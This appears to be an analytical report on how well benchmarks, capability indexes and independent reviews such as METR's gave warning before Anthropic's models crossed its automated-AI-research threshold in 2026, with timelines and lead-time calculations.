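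Suppose a developer had needed safeguards ready before models reached 24 hours. Under the January forecast, it would have had until the end of December, more than 11 months away. At the revised pace, models would have crossed that threshold in late May, so the developer would have had only about four months. The data that would have corrected the forecast arrived in February, when about three of those months were left.

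### Acting when tests could not rule a threshold out

A developer can act before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model could significantly help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out.

By early 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with AI research. One of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, according to a post that wunan quotes on LessWrong. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, then defined as the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult, according to the summary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*.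 It published a report arguing that the risks were very low, although under its policy this was required only after a model had crossed the threshold.

With its tests nearly saturated, Anthropic relied on other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists unpublished research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model. In its original review, METR (2026) found the survey weak because it had few respondents, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

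METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's decision was probably right, but the evidence available at the time would not have convinced METR.

OpenAI made the opposite decision the same month. It wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had.

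Under this kind of rule, greater uncertainty leads to earlier action. Suppose a company acts when the upper end of the confidence interval reaches a threshold, instead of waiting for the central estimate to reach it. For Opus 4.6, the upper end was 66 hours and the central estimate was 12 hours, a difference of 2.5 doublings. At four months per doubling, the company would act about ten months earlier. With a better test and a narrower interval, it would act later. A saturated test can therefore still lead to safe decisions, but the company may adopt safeguards it does not need and cannot tell how close its models really are to the threshold.

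The rule also depends on the company's willingness to apply it. Anthropic did not treat the research threshold as crossed for Claude Mythos 5.2, although the model's card, released in November 2026, describes that judgement as uncertain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the card's other main threshold decisions but objects to this one.

### The companies' own indexes

Anthropic also tracks its models on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to eight of its leading models, ending with Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable, scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

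Those results could mean that progress had become faster, or that Mythos Preview was a single jump on an otherwise steady trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the single-jump explanation, but that results for unreleased models, published in November, contradict it. Adding those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Outsiders who had followed only public models would have had a weaker warning than Anthropic's staff.

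It is also hard to tell from an index whether a rate has doubled. If the normal pace is 13.6 points a year, 1.9 times that pace is 25.8 points and double is 27.2. After a full year, the two would differ by only 1.4 points, not much more than Opus 4.7's distance from the line.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index had risen steadily, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. An index can show that a model is above the trend, but explaining why requires information about how the company developed it.

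### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR had access to much of that information at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, it spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

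METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On AECI, the estimated speed-up was a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. These explanations have opposite implications for a warning. If the old scores were too low, for example because of poor harnesses, part of the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Re-running the old models in a current harness could test this, if Anthropic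 still has them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very uncertain about this. Other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers reported signs that it might soon.

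Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also cautions that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause, and can examine only an index whose benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

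Cotra, who did not work on the investigation or see the removed evidence, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. In Anthropic's 81-fold example, if computation still grows threefold a year, better methods have to supply the other factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods that used to improve threefold a year must now make three years' progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

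Cotra estimated the necessary increase at 4 to 9 times, allowing for uncertainty in the first step. The present figure might be around 10, because researchers use up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12, though such self-reports are unreliable.

METR's November 2025 report treated a more than tenfold speed-up of researchers as one of two danger signs, and judged it unlikely within six months. If Cotra's rough estimate is right, Anthropic was near that level less than a year later. That judgement concerned OpenAI, and could still have been correct for the six months it covered. But anyone who took "very low" risk to mean that the danger was years away would have been badly wrong.

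### How much warning there was

The research threshold is harder to predict than a level of ability. A steady trend shows when models will reach a threshold of 40 hours, but extending the trend can't predict a doubling of the growth rate, because a straight line assumes that the rate stays the same. The change becomes visible only after models have improved at the new pace for some time. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, an index took two or three months to detect it.

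Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows how Anthropic's statements changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Together with METR's reviews, they give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date by which METR later considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold |
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
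| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of about twice the earlier rate |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |

The explicit public warning came eight days before the company's determination. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, the determination came almost four months late.

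The August figure shows that the July models were close to the threshold, whether or not they had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from these models were low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using numbers from the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had written in that version that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. A public statement that the factor was "about 2" would have been a better warning than one that it was "less than 2".

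Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Relying on expectations can recover some of the warning time that a rate threshold loses. But because Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, outsiders cannot calculate the lead time or later check whether the forecast was right.

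Most forecasters outside the company had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Four days before Anthropic's filing, Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed the threshold.

The other route to the threshold, replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, may come with more warning. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. That would leave about a year of warning. Like other steady extrapolations, the forecast could be too slow, because automation could itself speed up the remaining steps.

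### Why a score rarely settles a threshold

Anthropic's research threshold depends on the cause of progress as well as its rate. An index could rise by the same amount because of automation, more staff or more computing power, but only automation counts toward the threshold. METR needed interviews and internal records even to guess at AI's share.

In biology, a company can have many measurements of a model's abilities without having defined a result that marks the threshold. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that the company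 has not specified what result would have changed its mind. Without a threshold value, one can estimate the current level and perhaps the growth rate, but not the remaining distance to the threshold, which the lead-time formula also requires.

METR's reviews have moved away from a single score. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including results on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and supplemented this with its own tests. In its review of Opus 5.5 later that month, METR (2026) said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

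A score can also relate to real ability differently at different points on the scale. In March, Cotra pointed out that people usually split a project lasting months into smaller pieces. If AI agents could do the same, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. AI might then be able to run a company's research much earlier than expected, if the company had assumed this would take a horizon of several months. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long and difficult task.

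Anthropic writes in its current policy that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, which would trigger less demanding safeguards. A fixed score on an index could serve this purpose. Unlike a doubling of the growth rate, it can be predicted by extending a trend, though reaching it would not show that AI was automating research.
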